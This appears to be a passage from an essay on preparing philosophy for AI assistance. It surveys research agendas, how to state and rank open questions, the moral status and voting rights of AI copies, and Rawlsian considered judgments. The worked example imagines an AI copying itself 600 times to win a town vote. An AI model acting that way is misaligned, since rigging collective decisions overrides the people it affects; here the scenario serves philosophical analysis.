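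Dai answered that the map grows exponentially and that nobody knows how much of it a given problem requires. Choosing which branches to explore takes judgment, which the AI may lack. People who have read the same arguments still reach different conclusions. The map could also become too large for anyone to read in time, especially if fast technological change keeps raising urgent new questions. Many people would then be tempted to let the AI decide.

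Dai saw this difficulty as a reason to slow AI development until people can solve the problems, while the other philosopher saw it as a reason to wait for better tools. Waiting looks reasonable for questions that nobody needs to answer soon, but the plan for a map still requires people who can read it and judge which branches matter. The plan also can't fully solve the problem of how AI should do philosophy, because that is a philosophical question too, and the one where the assistants' help would be hardest to trust.

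Dai and the philosopher who favoured waiting disagreed less about what to do next. In *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems*, Dai proposed that philosophers start by making neglected problems legible, meaning clear to the people who decide what gets worked on. The philosopher agreed that this was valuable, mainly because it would make people more likely to use future AI on those problems. So even someone who wants to leave these problems for AI to solve can have good reason to write them down now.

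### Flaws that developers will fix anyway

Another objection is that preparation aimed at AI's present weaknesses will soon be pointless because developers will fix them anyway. Ord listed this as one of the ways early work loses its value.

Clay and Ontiveros's record gives the objection some support. In 2023 they listed six kinds of tool, from ones that recommend reading to ones that turn arguments into formal logic and reason with them. They set the last two kinds aside as more speculative, saying only that these had a good chance of existing by 2100. By November 2026 their prototype, Pensatura, was already doing some of what they had described for those two kinds. Gemini 2.5, a general-purpose model, could also compile the dire wolf report without inventing references, so a philosopher who had spent 2023 building a special tool for that job might have gained little from the work.

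But developers are most likely to fix flaws that their customers can see, such as invented references or code that fails. A model that gives too little weight to a promise, or drops a good argument at the first objection, can still sound sensible to most people who ask it for moral advice. Developers may fix these faults too if philosophical skill comes with general intelligence. Bentham's Bulldog takes that possibility seriously but still wants people to write tests of philosophical ability and train models not to give sloppy answers.

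Work done now should not depend on the faults of any one model. A guide to the prompts that made Gemini 2.5 write better about ethics is already out of date. A set of arguments with experts' ratings and their reasons for them could still be useful for testing a model from 2030, provided the model hasn't seen it in training.

### Preparing for systems that don't exist yet

Critics have long accused philosophers who work on future technology of only speculating. Seth Lazar answers this charge in *Anticipatory AI Ethics* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Anticipatory ethics tries to identify the moral problems of a technology early enough to shape it.

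Critics also object on moral grounds that such work feeds companies' hype, takes attention from present harms and dwells on the worst outcomes. Lazar replies that saying what would follow if AI gained some ability is not advertising. Whether concern about future harms crowds out concern about present ones is an empirical question, and ethicists are free to study less extreme outcomes.

The objections about knowledge are harder to answer. People predict social change badly, and they often reason as if a technology's design alone determined its effects. Lazar proposes staying within a "technological horizon", the range of possible futures that people can reasonably understand from today's AI and institutions. Ethicists can then point out particular dangers and opportunities without forecasting how everything will turn out.

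As evidence that this works, Lazar cites research on machine-learning systems that discriminate against minorities. The harm so far has been smaller than the research literature might have led people to fear, and Lazar credits the researchers who gave early warnings and proposed remedies. That may be right, but it is hard to tell whether their work reduced the harm or the fears were exaggerated.

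Lazar also considers the objection that early speculation, even if correct, may be useless once people have better evidence. This objection applies directly to groundwork. Lazar suggests in reply that people prepare the philosophical equivalent of standard operating procedures, which could be adapted at short notice. The usefulness of these procedures depends on whether transformative AI will resemble today's systems and arrive in a world much like today's. Lazar thinks both are likely enough to make the work worthwhile, but accepts that reasonable experts disagree.

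The four kinds of groundwork depend on this bet to different degrees. A procedure for checking AI arguments may fail if future systems reason in ways people can't follow, and a ranking of questions may leave out problems nobody has thought of yet. Training people to find the weak step in an argument is safer, because they can use that skill on many kinds of AI. A dated record of what people thought about lying or eating animals in 2026 depends on the bet least, since it describes the present.

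## Lists of open questions and how to state and rank them

Philosophers and research groups have already written several lists of open questions about value, mostly to help people choose a topic. Lists for AI-assisted research need to state the questions more precisely, because an AI system may adopt one interpretation of a vague question without saying so and produce many arguments about it overnight. A philosopher would usually clarify the question before working on it for a year.

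### The main catalogues

Wei Dai's *Problems in AI Alignment that philosophers could potentially contribute to* (2019) is a one-page list of problems in alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals they should. Dai suspected that few philosophers worked on alignment partly because they didn't know how many of its problems were philosophical. Some of the list's nine headings are standard topics, such as decision theory (the study of rational choice) and the fair distribution of AI's benefits. Others are unusual. Under "metaphilosophy", Dai asks what philosophy is, what makes philosophical reasoning correct, and how to build such reasoning into an AI. "Metaphilosophical paternalism" is about whether people who receive a share of AI's benefits would use it well if they relied on their own philosophical abilities. "Metaethical policing" means checking alignment proposals for hidden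 assumptions about what morality is.

Dai's later list, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025), adds problems with particular theories, including utilitarianism, and problems that arise from the interaction of human nature and AI, such as the chance that the power AI gives people will corrupt their values. It also covers strategic questions, such as whether a short pause in AI development would achieve much less than a long one.

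The Global Priorities Institute's *Philosophy Research Agenda* (2024) is far more detailed. The institute, now closed, was a research centre at Oxford that studied how to do the most good. Its agenda covers the long-term future, the moral importance of different minds, the risks and opportunities of AI, and general issues such as how to act under moral uncertainty, in about 50 pages. Most entries consist of a question, a paragraph on why it matters, and references. One entry is about the "critical level" of welfare, below which there is reason to avoid creating a life. Its questions are where that level lies, which human and animal lives are above it, and what the answer implies for efforts to improve the long-term future.

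LSE's Global Priorities Research Group, which launched in October 2026, is still writing its agenda. LSE's *Research Officers for the Global Priorities Research Group (GPRG)* advertises two four-year posts whose holders will help set the agenda and spend at least half their time on it. The group's leader, Andreas Mogensen, contributed to the Oxford institute's 2020 agenda, so the two agendas will probably overlap. PhilEvents' *1st London Workshop on Global Priorities Research* lists the themes of the group's first workshop, which include the ethical challenges of transformative AI and foundational questions about how to set priorities.

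Forethought starts from the decisions people will face. *Our research* describes "grand challenges" as developments that will force people to make important, hard-to-reverse choices in rapid succession, such as new weapons of mass destruction, races to grab resources in space, and digital beings that deserve moral consideration. Forethought's interviews raise more philosophical questions. In *Could AI help solve philosophy*, Dai and the interviewer discuss whether a good future requires philosophers to converge or whether well-designed institutions would be enough.

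On AI welfare, Weinberg describes the agenda of the Artificial Consciousness Initiative at the University of Toronto. Its topics include what would indicate that an AI is conscious, whether its experiences would be pleasant or unpleasant, and what moral status it would have. The Oxford agenda covers similar topics in more detail, with separate sections on strict and permissive criteria for consciousness, the evidence for applying them, and preparing to live alongside digital minds.

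| Catalogue | Scope | Precision | Ranking | Uptake so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dai, 2019 | Philosophy relevant to AI alignment | Questions of a line or two | None | Many links, little traceable research |
| Global Priorities Institute | How to do the most good | Explained questions with references | None | Working groups, a paper, student theses |
| LSE group | Similar, with an emphasis on AI | Themes only | None yet | Too early to tell |
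| Forethought | Decisions that fast AI progress may force | Broad challenges, some with long reports | None | Mostly its own research |
| Toronto initiative | AI consciousness and welfare | Themes only | None | Too early to tell |

The Oxford institute chose topics on which it thought progress was possible and good work might not otherwise happen, but it didn't rank them. Dai has explained that the 2019 list aimed to be comprehensive rather than to set priorities. At that time, Dai still hoped that a large share of philosophers would turn to these problems once powerful AI was close, which would have left enough people to work on everything.

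### Did anyone follow up Dai's list?

In the October 2025 exchange with Ord, Dai wrote that a few philosophers had called the list helpful or said they would think about working on some of its problems, but that after six years Dai knew of no concrete follow-ups. Ord replied that nearly all academic philosophers had never heard of these possibilities, and that persuading someone to change their life's work usually takes hours of conversation. Ord estimated that perhaps 50 philosophers engage with AI safety or effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. Some of them hadn't seen the list, and others weren't convinced that its problems were the best ones for them to work on.

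Dai's remark still seems to hold if a follow-up means a research project that someone began because of the list. There is certainly more work on the same questions now. *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* discusses how AI could learn to reason well about philosophy. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad defend a claim about alignment that they think holds on many different views of what morality is, which is the kind of analysis Dai wanted under "metaethical policing". *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026) links directly to the list. But influence is hard to trace because academic philosophers were already studying many of these questions, such as infinite ethics.

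The Oxford institute's agendas had more visible results. *Updates from the Global Priorities Institute and how to get involved* describes working groups on particular questions. One asked whether people who dislike risk should prefer safe, short-term projects, such as global health work, to uncertain attempts to prevent human extinction. Mogensen then wrote a paper showing that the answer depends on whether such people care about the difference they make or about the total value in the world. Effective Thesis, a service that helps students choose research topics, also sends them to the agenda in its *Global priorities research*.

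This doesn't prove that the institute wrote better questions, because it also employed researchers to answer them, while Dai had a web page. Global Priorities Institute records 20 academic workshops, a summer fellowship and a training programme for economists. The comparison suggests that a list needs people whose jobs include acting on it, or at least funders who will pay for answers.

### Making problems legible

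Dai wants philosophers to make problems legible before they try to solve them because, as *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems* argues, company leaders and policymakers are unlikely to delay a model over a problem they can't see. Suppose a company's new model has two unsolved problems. It sometimes reveals customers' private messages, and its design assumes, without anyone having noticed, that a thousand suffering copies of an AI are no worse than one. The leaders will probably delay the launch until someone fixes the leak, which is legible, and then launch the model with the illegible assumption about copies still in place.

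If so, an engineer who fixes the leak also brings the launch forward, which leaves less time for the problem about copies. Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems can have little value for preventing catastrophe, or even do harm. But a philosopher who quietly solves the problem about copies may not help much either, because the company is unlikely to adopt a solution to a problem it doesn't know it has. Explaining the problem to the company avoids both difficulties. Dai thinks making an illegible problem highly legible is almost as good as solving it.

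The weakest step is the assumption that leaders will wait. One commenter pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after its chatbot Grok had produced pro-Hitler messages. Leaders might likewise launch despite knowing about the problem with copies. Another commenter noted that legibility comes in degrees, and that trying to solve a half-understood problem may be the best way to clarify it.

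These objections weaken Dai's claim that fixing legible problems can be harmful more than they weaken the advice to write down illegible ones. Even if no company ever delayed a launch, funders would need to know about a problem before they could pay for work on it. Dai offers the 2025 list partly as a guide for funders, and hopes that future AI advisers will understand the problems even if current leaders don't.

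The commenter who doubted that leaders would wait also asked for examples and suspected that many neglected problems are neglected for good reason. That worry is fair. A good statement of a problem can answer it, unlike a general appeal to make problems legible, because the statement gives readers enough detail to decide that the problem isn't worth their time.

### What a usable problem statement contains

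A stranger should be able to start work from the statement without guessing what its author meant. It should have six parts:

- definitions of the terms on which the answer turns
- the main rival answers, including the view that the question rests on a mistake, if anyone holds it
- the strongest known arguments for and against each answer
- what would count as progress, short of a final answer
- which questions this one depends on, and which depend on it
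- which decisions the answer would affect, and who makes them

An exchange about Dai's 2019 list shows why definitions matter. Dai asked how two AIs that want to merge should combine their preferences. A reader found this odd, because surely the AIs would do it however they wanted. Dai replied that the question was mostly about how people should program AIs to merge, but could also be about what a user should say if a cautious AI asked for advice. A programmer and a user need different answers, and an AI system given Dai's original wording could have answered either question, or the one the reader had in mind.

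AI Impacts' *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom* argues that the lack of precise definitions is the main obstacle both to expanding philosophy and to automating it. That seems too strong, because people can define "utilitarianism" precisely and still disagree about whether it is true. A definition can also settle a dispute unfairly. Defining a "person" as a living human being, for example, rules out AI persons without argument. A problem statement should use definitions that supporters of each rival answer could accept.

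The part about progress addresses another complaint about Dai's list. A commenter argued that it mixed questions that still allow useful work with questions that philosophers had taken as far as they could, such as what philosophy is, and that people who took up the finished ones would only become frustrated. This sorting is debatable, since philosophers still argue about most of the questions the commenter considered finished. But a statement can reduce the risk of frustration by naming smaller results that would help. In population ethics, which studies the value of creating people, philosophers have proved that every possible theory has some implication that most people find hard to accept. These proofs show what we must choose between, though they don't establish which theory is right. Mathematicians' problem lists can usually omit this part because everyone knows what a solution would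 look like.

### A worked example: counting copies of an AI

One of Dai's questions about AI's moral status is how to allocate votes to copies of an AI. Suppose a town with 600 human voters must decide whether to build a power station for a data centre, and the law also gives one AI system a vote. The night before the vote, the system makes 600 copies of itself. The system and its copies all support the power station, and every human opposes it. If each copy has a vote, the proposal passes by 601 votes to 600.

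In this example, a copy is a separately running program that starts with the same trained model and memories as the original. Copies start to differ as soon as they receive different information. A vote is a share in a collective decision. An interest is something that can make a being's life go better or worse, such as avoiding pain. The example assumes the AI has interests that matter morally, because otherwise there would be nothing to count.

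There are at least four answers about votes:

- Every copy has a full vote.
- The original and all its copies share one vote.
- A copy earns its own vote once it has lived apart from the original for long enough.
- No AI votes, and the law protects AI interests in another way, such as through a human representative.

The best argument for giving every copy a vote is that identical twins get one vote each, and nobody thinks their similarity is a reason to take one away. If copies lead separate lives, each has its own stake in the result. The main objection is that anyone with enough computers could make enough copies to decide the election.

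A shared vote removes that temptation, but it becomes unfair as copies grow apart. If one copy spends ten years nursing patients while another trades shares, they might want opposite things from the government. A waiting period treats copies more like children, whom parents also create and who also vote only after some years. But parents can't produce 600 children overnight or count on them all to vote the same way, so an owner willing to wait could still win. Refusing votes to all AIs prevents this kind of rigging, but an AI's representative may not know what the AI wants or may have little reason to fight for it.

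Interests raise a different problem. If 601 copies suffer in exactly the same way, is that 601 times as bad as one copy suffering? It seems more plausible to count every copy. If exact duplicates added nothing, as some people may think, then anyone who had already caused one copy pain could repeat the same pain in 600 others without making things worse, yet changing one small detail in each would create 600 more victims. But it's not always clear how many copies there are. Some computers do each calculation twice to catch errors, and it would be strange if switching on this safeguard doubled the suffering. Counting every copy also means that, if copies with good lives were cheap enough to make, their combined interests could outweigh everyone else's.

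The question of whether each copy should get a vote can therefore have a different answer from the question of whether its interests count. The danger of rigged elections is a good reason not to give every copy a vote, but it is no reason to think that copies suffer less. A town could, without contradiction, give the AI and its copies one vote between them and still count each copy's pain in full.

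Progress on votes could begin with a small proof. Consider three conditions:

- Every being with its own stake has an equal vote.
- No voter can increase their side's share of the vote by making copies.
- Each copy has its own stake, and an AI may make as many copies as it likes.

Suppose the AI and its copies number *k*, and all *N* other voters oppose them. The first and third conditions give the AI's side a share of *k* ÷ (*N* + *k*), which rises with every copy. In the town, it rises from 1 in 601 to 601 in 1,201. That increase breaks the second condition, so no voting system can meet all three.

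Each answer has a drawback. Giving every copy a full vote leaves elections open to rigging. Making copies share a vote denies equality to beings with their own stakes, and a legal limit on copying takes away the freedom to copy. A waiting period denies equality to new copies and only delays the rigging. The next step would be to study compromises. For example, the law could give an AI and its copies a combined vote equal to the square root of their number. In the town, 601 copies would have about 25 votes, so copying would still bring some advantage but wouldn't decide the election. It would also be useful to have a test for when two copies have diverged enough to count as separate voters.

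The answer about interests depends on whether AI systems can have interests at all, and on how to compare one being's well-being with another's. Dai warns in *Wei Dai's Shortform* that solving AI welfare may require a good understanding of consciousness, a notoriously hard problem. The answer about votes depends on what voting is for. Copies have a stronger claim to votes if voting exists to protect interests than if it exists to pool independent opinions, since 601 copies with the same memories provide hardly more independent opinion than one. The proof depends on none of this, so people could use it now. Dai's question about merging AIs depends on the answer about votes. If two copies have two votes, they may lose one by merging, which would give them a reason to stay apart.

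Legislators would need to answer the question about votes before granting AI systems political rights. The current trend is against such rights, and Idaho and Utah have laws that deny AI legal personhood. The answer to the question about interests would affect AI companies much sooner, because they already run many copies of the same model at once and decide when to start and stop each copy.

### How to rank questions

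Four criteria help to decide which questions should come first:

- The stakes are how much better people's decisions would be with a good answer.
- Urgency depends on how soon someone will make those decisions anyway, and how hard they will be to reverse.
- A question gains priority if many others depend on it, and loses some if it must wait for answers to others.
- AI labour may be able to do most of the work on a question or hardly any of it.

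A reader commenting on *Introducing GPI's new research agenda* offered a diagram that rearranged the Oxford institute's questions so that each category built on the one before.

It is better to keep two rankings of open questions, one for AI and one for people. If AI can do most of the work on a question, it should go near the top of the AI list and near the bottom of the human one. How much the rankings differ depends on how different philosophy is from the sciences. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* describes the philosopher Timothy Williamson's view that philosophy is a non-natural science, like mathematics. If Williamson is right, AI that becomes very good at mathematics may soon be able to do much of philosophy too. Forethought, by contrast, argues that people can't always leave the grand challenges to future AI.

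The table applies the criteria to the questions about correct philosophical reasoning and about copies. It also applies them to a question from the Global Priorities Institute about how to evaluate outcomes if the universe is infinite. If the universe already contains infinitely many happy people and infinitely many miserable ones, it's unclear how helping one more person could improve the total.

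| Question | Stakes | Urgency | Dependence | Help from AI labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What makes an AI's philosophical reasoning good? | Very high | High, since people already use it | Trust in most other AI answers depends on it | Limited, since AI would be judging itself |
| How should we count copies of an AI? | High, if AI has interests | High for interests, low for votes | Partly waits for work on consciousness | Large for voting rules, smaller for interests |
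| How should we evaluate infinite outcomes? | Possibly unlimited | Low | Affects many theories of value | Large, since much of it is mathematical |

On the list for people, the question about reasoning should come first because it is urgent, other answers depend on it, and AI can give only limited help with it. Copies come second, because how companies treat them may already matter. Infinite outcomes come third, because few decisions in the next several years will depend on them. Infinite outcomes would rank higher on the list for AI, since an AI could explore the mathematics while people worked on something else. The voting half of the question about copies would also rank higher on that list.

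The question about reasoning should rank first only if it is stated narrowly. *Wei Dai's Shortform* suggests that solving metaphilosophy may take at least several decades, judging by the pace of comparable fields. A critic has replied that work on metaphilosophy needs a dramatically smaller scope than solving every problem or finding a perfect standard of truth. Both points favour splitting the question into smaller ones. People could make progress in a year on a question such as "How can a reviewer tell whether an AI has answered an objection or only restated its view?"

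Stakes are the hardest criterion to apply fairly. Under ordinary expected-value reasoning, even a tiny chance of producing infinite value has infinite expected value. The question about infinite outcomes would then outrank almost everything else on the list, however unlikely it was to matter. Some philosophers think people should often discount tiny chances of enormous effects, and the Global Priorities Institute also lists whether to do so as an open question. So anyone who ranks questions by their stakes has already assumed an answer to one of them. That is also true of the ranking above, which uses rough grades and lets urgency decide between high-stakes questions, but readers can see this choice and reorder the table if they reject it.

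Rankings also need to change with events. If a parliament announced a bill to give AI systems the vote, the voting half of the question about copies would deserve attention before either of the others.

### When a list fixes its authors' framing

A list can lead everyone to ask the same wrong question. It also directs attention to what the people who wrote it already care about. In reply to Dai's 2019 list, one researcher offered priorities that they said had almost no overlap with Dai's. These included what it means for a system to have goals, and whether people can break hard thinking into small pieces and check each one separately. Another commenter most wanted philosophers to study when people should be sad about an AI takeover and when they should be happy about it. These people saw different gaps because they had different views of what makes AI dangerous.

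The Oxford institute faced the same difficulty even though it tried not to take sides. It said that it wasn't collectively advocating any view and that its researchers disagreed about basic premises. But it started from an impartial perspective, from which everyone's interests count, and treated the limits of that perspective as relevant but not as its main focus. A philosopher who thinks that ethics begins with duties to one's family and community would have listed different questions.

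AI labour makes this problem worse. A doctoral student who thinks a question is badly put can spend a chapter saying so. If AI systems take the question's wording as given across thousands of tasks, they may produce a large literature before anyone challenges the wording, and people will then be reluctant to discard the work.

One remedy is to word the same question in rival ways and have AI work on each version. Asking "How should we count copies of an AI?" presupposes that the main task is to add up individuals. Someone worried about concentrated power might ask who should be allowed to make copies, and how many. Someone who thinks obligations come from relationships might ask what a company owes to a system it has chosen to duplicate. The first rewording leads toward licences and limits on computing power, and perhaps hardly involves voting. The second might lead to the conclusion that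 it is wrong to create copies casually, however pleasant their lives would be. People who hold these views should write the rewordings, because an AI trained mostly on the existing literature may reproduce the framings already common there.

Another remedy is to revise lists on a schedule. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2020), in *Research Agenda*, put "the longtermism paradigm" first among the Oxford institute's topics. By 2024, the institute had dropped this title as confusing, because "longtermism" also names a particular view about the importance of the long-term future. The revised agenda discusses that view in one section among many. A title that names a contested answer can make a list seem meant to promote that answer, and the authors may not notice until they return to the list. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies worst-case risks from AI, has published plans for 2027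 on one of its current agendas and, in *Research*, marks its 2020 page on priority areas as outdated. Readers who reach an old list through a search engine, as AI systems often will, need that kind of warning.

Researchers need questions to stay the same long enough to answer them, and rewriting the list every year could lead to repeated fights over whose topics get funding. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the wording fixed for a year or two, allow anyone to attach a rival version at any time, and reopen a question early if events make it more or less urgent. Old versions should remain available so that later readers can see which questions were removed and why. The people who revise the list should also change. LSE is giving its new researchers a say in the agenda, though all of them will have trained in philosophy or a related discipline. Dai has said that the 2019 post should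 have invited readers to add their own lists, and the researcher with the nearly disjoint list did so without being asked.

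## Considered moral judgments as evidence

Moral philosophers use people's judgments about cases roughly as scientists use observations. That is why the trolley case on the bridge is a problem for the principle of always saving the most lives. But moral judgments people make when they are angry, badly informed or hoping to gain something are poor evidence. The philosopher John Rawls tried to say which judgments should count.

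### Rawls's conditions

Rawls (1951), in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, set seven conditions for a considered judgment. Take a housing officer who has one vacant ground-floor flat and two applicants, a wheelchair user who applied last month and a man who has waited three years. The officer judges that the wheelchair user should have it. This is a considered judgment if:

1. The officer will not suffer for deciding either way.
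2. The officer has nothing to gain personally from the decision.
3. The conflict is real, and preferably of a familiar kind. Judgments about imaginary cases don't count.
4. The officer has looked into the facts, and both applicants have had a fair chance to state their case.
5. The officer feels certain.
6. The judgment is stable, meaning that competent judges at other times and places decide similar cases the same way.
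7. The officer did not reach it by deliberately applying an ethical theory, though a common-sense rule such as "keep your promises" is allowed.

The officer must also be a competent judge. Rawls defines this as a person of at least normal intelligence who knows ordinary facts about the world, is willing to reconsider, tries to allow for their own biases, and can imagine what each applicant's interest means to that applicant. Rawls deliberately left the judge's moral opinions out of the definition. If only people who accepted a principle counted as competent, their judgments would automatically support it.

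*A Theory of Justice* (Rawls 1999, first published in 1971) gives a looser definition of considered judgments, as those in which our moral capacities are most likely to show "without distortion". The person has the ability, opportunity and desire to judge correctly, so we can set aside judgments that people make hesitantly, when upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain. This definition doesn't exclude imaginary cases, and it is the one moral philosophers usually have in mind. The older list is still useful for recording judgments, because it breaks "without distortion" into conditions that a researcher can ask about.

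A gut reaction may not pass these tests. In *Ethics and Intuitions*, Singer (2005) describes an experiment in which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt told people about an adult brother and sister who have sex once, in secret, using two forms of contraception, and neither is harmed. Most people quickly said it was wrong. They gave reasons that the story had already ruled out, and many kept their answer when they ran out of reasons. They might still be right, but their answer becomes a considered judgment only if they still hold it after calmly considering the facts.

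A survey preference may also fall short because it isn't a moral judgment. Someone who says in a survey that long-waiting applicants should get flats first may be reporting what they would like, perhaps because they are on the waiting list. A survey that asks what is right can collect considered judgments, but only if it gives people the facts and enough time.

An expert's careful verdict may still be the wrong kind of evidence. If a utilitarian decides who should get a flat by calculating which applicant would benefit more, that verdict can't be used to test utilitarianism. Baderin (2017) argues in *Reflective Equilibrium: Individual or Public?* that the public's judgments about cases are better for this purpose than philosophers', because commitments to principles have tainted them less. Expertise doesn't remove ordinary errors either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective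 Equilibrium* cites a 2015 study by Schwitzgebel and Cushman in which the order and wording of cases influenced professional philosophers' judgments, even those of specialists in the topic.

### Reflective equilibrium and the surgeon

Considered judgments and principles can both be wrong. Rawls proposed that people adjust each to the other until they cohere, and called the resulting state reflective equilibrium.

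*The Trolley Problem* (Thomson, 1985) describes a surgeon with five patients who will die today without transplants. Two need a lung, two need a kidney and one needs a heart. A healthy young man with the right blood type comes in for a check-up and declines to give up his organs. The surgeon could kill him and save all five.

The principle that one should always save the most lives gives a plausible answer when a trolley driver whose brakes have failed can steer away from five workmen towards one. But it also implies that a surgeon should kill one healthy person to transplant his organs into five dying patients, and everyone Thomson asked said that this would be wrong. Most people are much surer of that judgment than of the principle, so they revise the principle.

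The philosopher Philippa Foot suggested a better principle, that killing one person is worse than letting five die. It fits both the judgment that a surgeon should not kill one person to save five with his organs and the judgment that the driver of a runaway trolley should steer away from five people toward one. A surgeon who refuses to operate only lets five people die, while a driver who fails to steer away kills five, which is worse than killing one.

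The next step is to test Foot's principle on a new case. A bystander at a switch, unlike the driver, would only be letting the five die by doing nothing, so the principle forbids throwing the switch. Thomson thought the bystander may throw it, so she rejected the principle.

Perhaps, then, it is wrong to use a person as a means. One test is whether the rescue would still work if the one person vanished beforehand, as the bystander's would but the surgeon's wouldn't. Thomson then imagined that the side track loops back towards the five, with a workman on it heavy enough to stop the trolley. The rescue now depends on hitting him, but Thomson doubted that an extra stretch of track could make so much moral difference.

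| Case | Thomson's judgment in 1985 | Save the most lives | Killing one is worse than letting five die | Don't use a person as a means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver steers towards one | Permissible | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Surgeon kills one | Wrong | Conflicts | Fits | Fits |
| Bystander throws the switch | Permissible | Fits | Conflicts | Fits |
| Bystander, looped track | Permissible | Fits | Conflicts | Conflicts |

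Up to this point Thomson had changed the principles and kept the judgments. In a 2008 paper she did the reverse, keeping a principle like Foot's and giving up the judgment that the bystander may throw the switch. Rechnitzer (2022), in *Turning the trolley with reflective equilibrium*, reconstructs that paper as a process in which Thomson alternates between improving the principles with the judgments held fixed and reconsidering the judgments with the principles held fixed. The process stops when neither step brings any improvement. Rechnitzer concludes that Thomson's change of mind was defensible but that her final position was not in equilibrium. Kamm (2024) has since defended the view that Thomson gave up.

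Rawls wanted people to do more than find principles that fit their existing opinions. In what he called the ideal case, they would consider every principle they could plausibly adopt, with all the relevant arguments, and might change their views radically. Philosophers call this wide reflective equilibrium, and Rawls doubted that anyone could reach it. AI could bring people much closer by producing enormous numbers of principles, arguments and test cases, but it is less clear where the moral judgments should come from.

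Rechnitzer also requires that people be able to give a plausible argument for each judgment they abandoned. Otherwise anyone could pick a very simple principle and throw out every judgment that conflicted with it. To apply this rule, people need to know what the original judgments were. Most people keep no record of theirs, but Thomson had published hers, so readers could see what changed between 1985 and 2008.

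### The independence argument

Imagine that in 2040 an AI system concludes that the surgeon may operate as long as nobody ever finds out. Most people have by then discussed ethics with similar systems for years, and 90% of them agree. Their agreement might confirm the conclusion, or it might only show that the systems are persuasive. This worry leads to an argument for recording moral judgments soon:

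- Considered judgments are inputs to moral inquiry.
- An input can check a conclusion only if it is independent of that conclusion.
- Judgments that AI has shaped are not independent of AI's conclusions.
- Therefore, people should preserve independent judgments before AI's influence spreads further.

Knight argues in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* that moral judgments are needed as inputs because nobody can derive moral principles from morally neutral facts. But this doesn't settle whose judgments matter. Rawls says that, for the purposes of his book, only the views of the reader and the author count. A philosopher in 2040 who took this approach might have little use for strangers' opinions from 2026. The approach in Rawls's 1951 paper suits an archive better because it involves finding principles that fit many people's judgments, so individual quirks tend to cancel out.

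Philosophers also disagree about whether the judgments people start with deserve any priority over later ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Catherine Elgin gives initial judgments modest priority, since a set of beliefs may cohere only because people have ignored whatever doesn't fit. Michael DePaul gives them none, and allows for changes in moral view that resemble a religious conversion. An archive of early judgments would carry more weight on Elgin's view, but on DePaul's it would still show which judgments people had given up.

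Rawls's seventh condition supports the claim about independence, since he introduced it to prevent circularity. We can't test a principle against judgments that people reached by applying it. Yet in the same paper he calls the causes of judgments irrelevant, whether they are emotions, upbringing or direct insight into moral truth. Taken strictly, this would admit as evidence a judgment that someone had absorbed from an AI without noticing. That seems too lenient when we are testing the AI's own conclusion.

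People's agreement with an AI's conclusion is weaker evidence that the conclusion is right when some of them are only repeating it. To use invented numbers, suppose that there is a right answer about the surgeon, and that people who judge for themselves agree with the AI's conclusion 80% of the time if it is right and 40% of the time if it is wrong. One such person's agreement doubles the odds that the conclusion is right (80 ÷ 40 = 2). If a random half of the population instead repeats the AI's conclusion, people will agree with a right conclusion 90% of the time and with a wrong one 70% of the time, so one person's agreement multiplies the odds by only about 1.3. If everyone repeats the AI's conclusion, their agreement is not evidence that it is right.

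Disagreement keeps more of its value as evidence than agreement does. Before the AI has any influence, one person's dissent cuts the odds to a third (20 ÷ 60). When half the population repeats the AI, each dissent still cuts the odds to a third (10 ÷ 30), but there are half as many dissenters. Independence is therefore a matter of degree, and the argument's "only if" is too strong. Partly influenced judgments are weaker evidence, so researchers would need more of them.

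Whether a judgment counts as shaped by AI depends on the kind of help the AI gave. A nurse judging whether a surgeon acted wrongly might ask an AI only how often lung transplants succeed, or might ask whether the surgeon was wrong and accept the answer. The nurse takes only facts from the AI in the first case but adopts its moral view in the second. Many cases fall in between, because an AI that supplies facts also chooses which ones to mention. Experiments, including a study by Landes and colleagues, have found that people readily follow AI's moral advice.

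A model's moral judgments can also depend on an archive. If the model was trained on the archive, it may agree with the judgments there only because it has learned to reproduce them. The archive would be a much better check on models that had not been trained on it.

Finally, the conclusion assumes that people couldn't collect equally independent judgments later. Researchers in 2040 could look for people who avoid AI, but such people would probably be few and unusual, and their teachers and friends might use it. A more serious problem is that an archive from 2026 won't contain judgments about cases nobody has thought of yet. For those, later researchers would have to reason from old judgments about similar cases or ask people who have grown up with AI.

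### Do judgments carry any weight?

Richard Brandt objected that nobody had given a reason to think that initial confidence in a moral belief makes it credible. If it doesn't, making such beliefs cohere might produce only a consistent fiction. Rawls's conditions don't remove this worry, because they concern how people judge and leave open what they conclude. In principle, someone could calmly and sincerely judge that we ought to kill people at random.

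Singer thinks science has strengthened the case against these judgments. Joshua Greene and colleagues scanned people's brains as they considered moral dilemmas. Areas associated with emotion were more active for "personal" harms, such as pushing the stranger off the bridge, than for impersonal ones, such as throwing the switch. The few people who approved of personal harm to save more lives also took longer to answer. Singer suggests that our ancestors could kill only at close range, so evolution gave us a strong aversion to pushing people and none to throwing switches. That would explain why people judge the two cases differently, but it would not be a reason to think the cases differ morally.

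Singer also rejects the comparison with science. A scientist can't discard observations without explaining what went wrong with them. But a moral theory is about what we ought to do, and it could conflict with all our ordinary judgments and still be the best theory.

T. M. Scanlon replies that considered judgments are credible because they have survived examination, not simply because people hold them. If Greene's results discredit the judgment about the bridge, people seeking a wide reflective equilibrium should drop it. Singer answers that a method which can absorb any criticism is close to vacuous. Scanlon largely accepts this, but says the method still rules out deciding in advance whether a class of judgments counts.

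Scanlon's position is stronger, because Singer's argument also relies on a moral judgment. Singer claims that it makes no moral difference whether a way of killing was possible a million years ago. Nearly everyone will agree, but brain scans can't establish it.

Even someone who sides with Singer could use an archive that records who makes each judgment, in which cases, how quickly and under what influences. Researchers need these details to explain a judgment away, and the same details would help people who want to rely on it. If Singer is right about nearly all of these judgments, though, the archive will be more useful to psychologists than to moral philosophers.

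### Other influences, and better judgment

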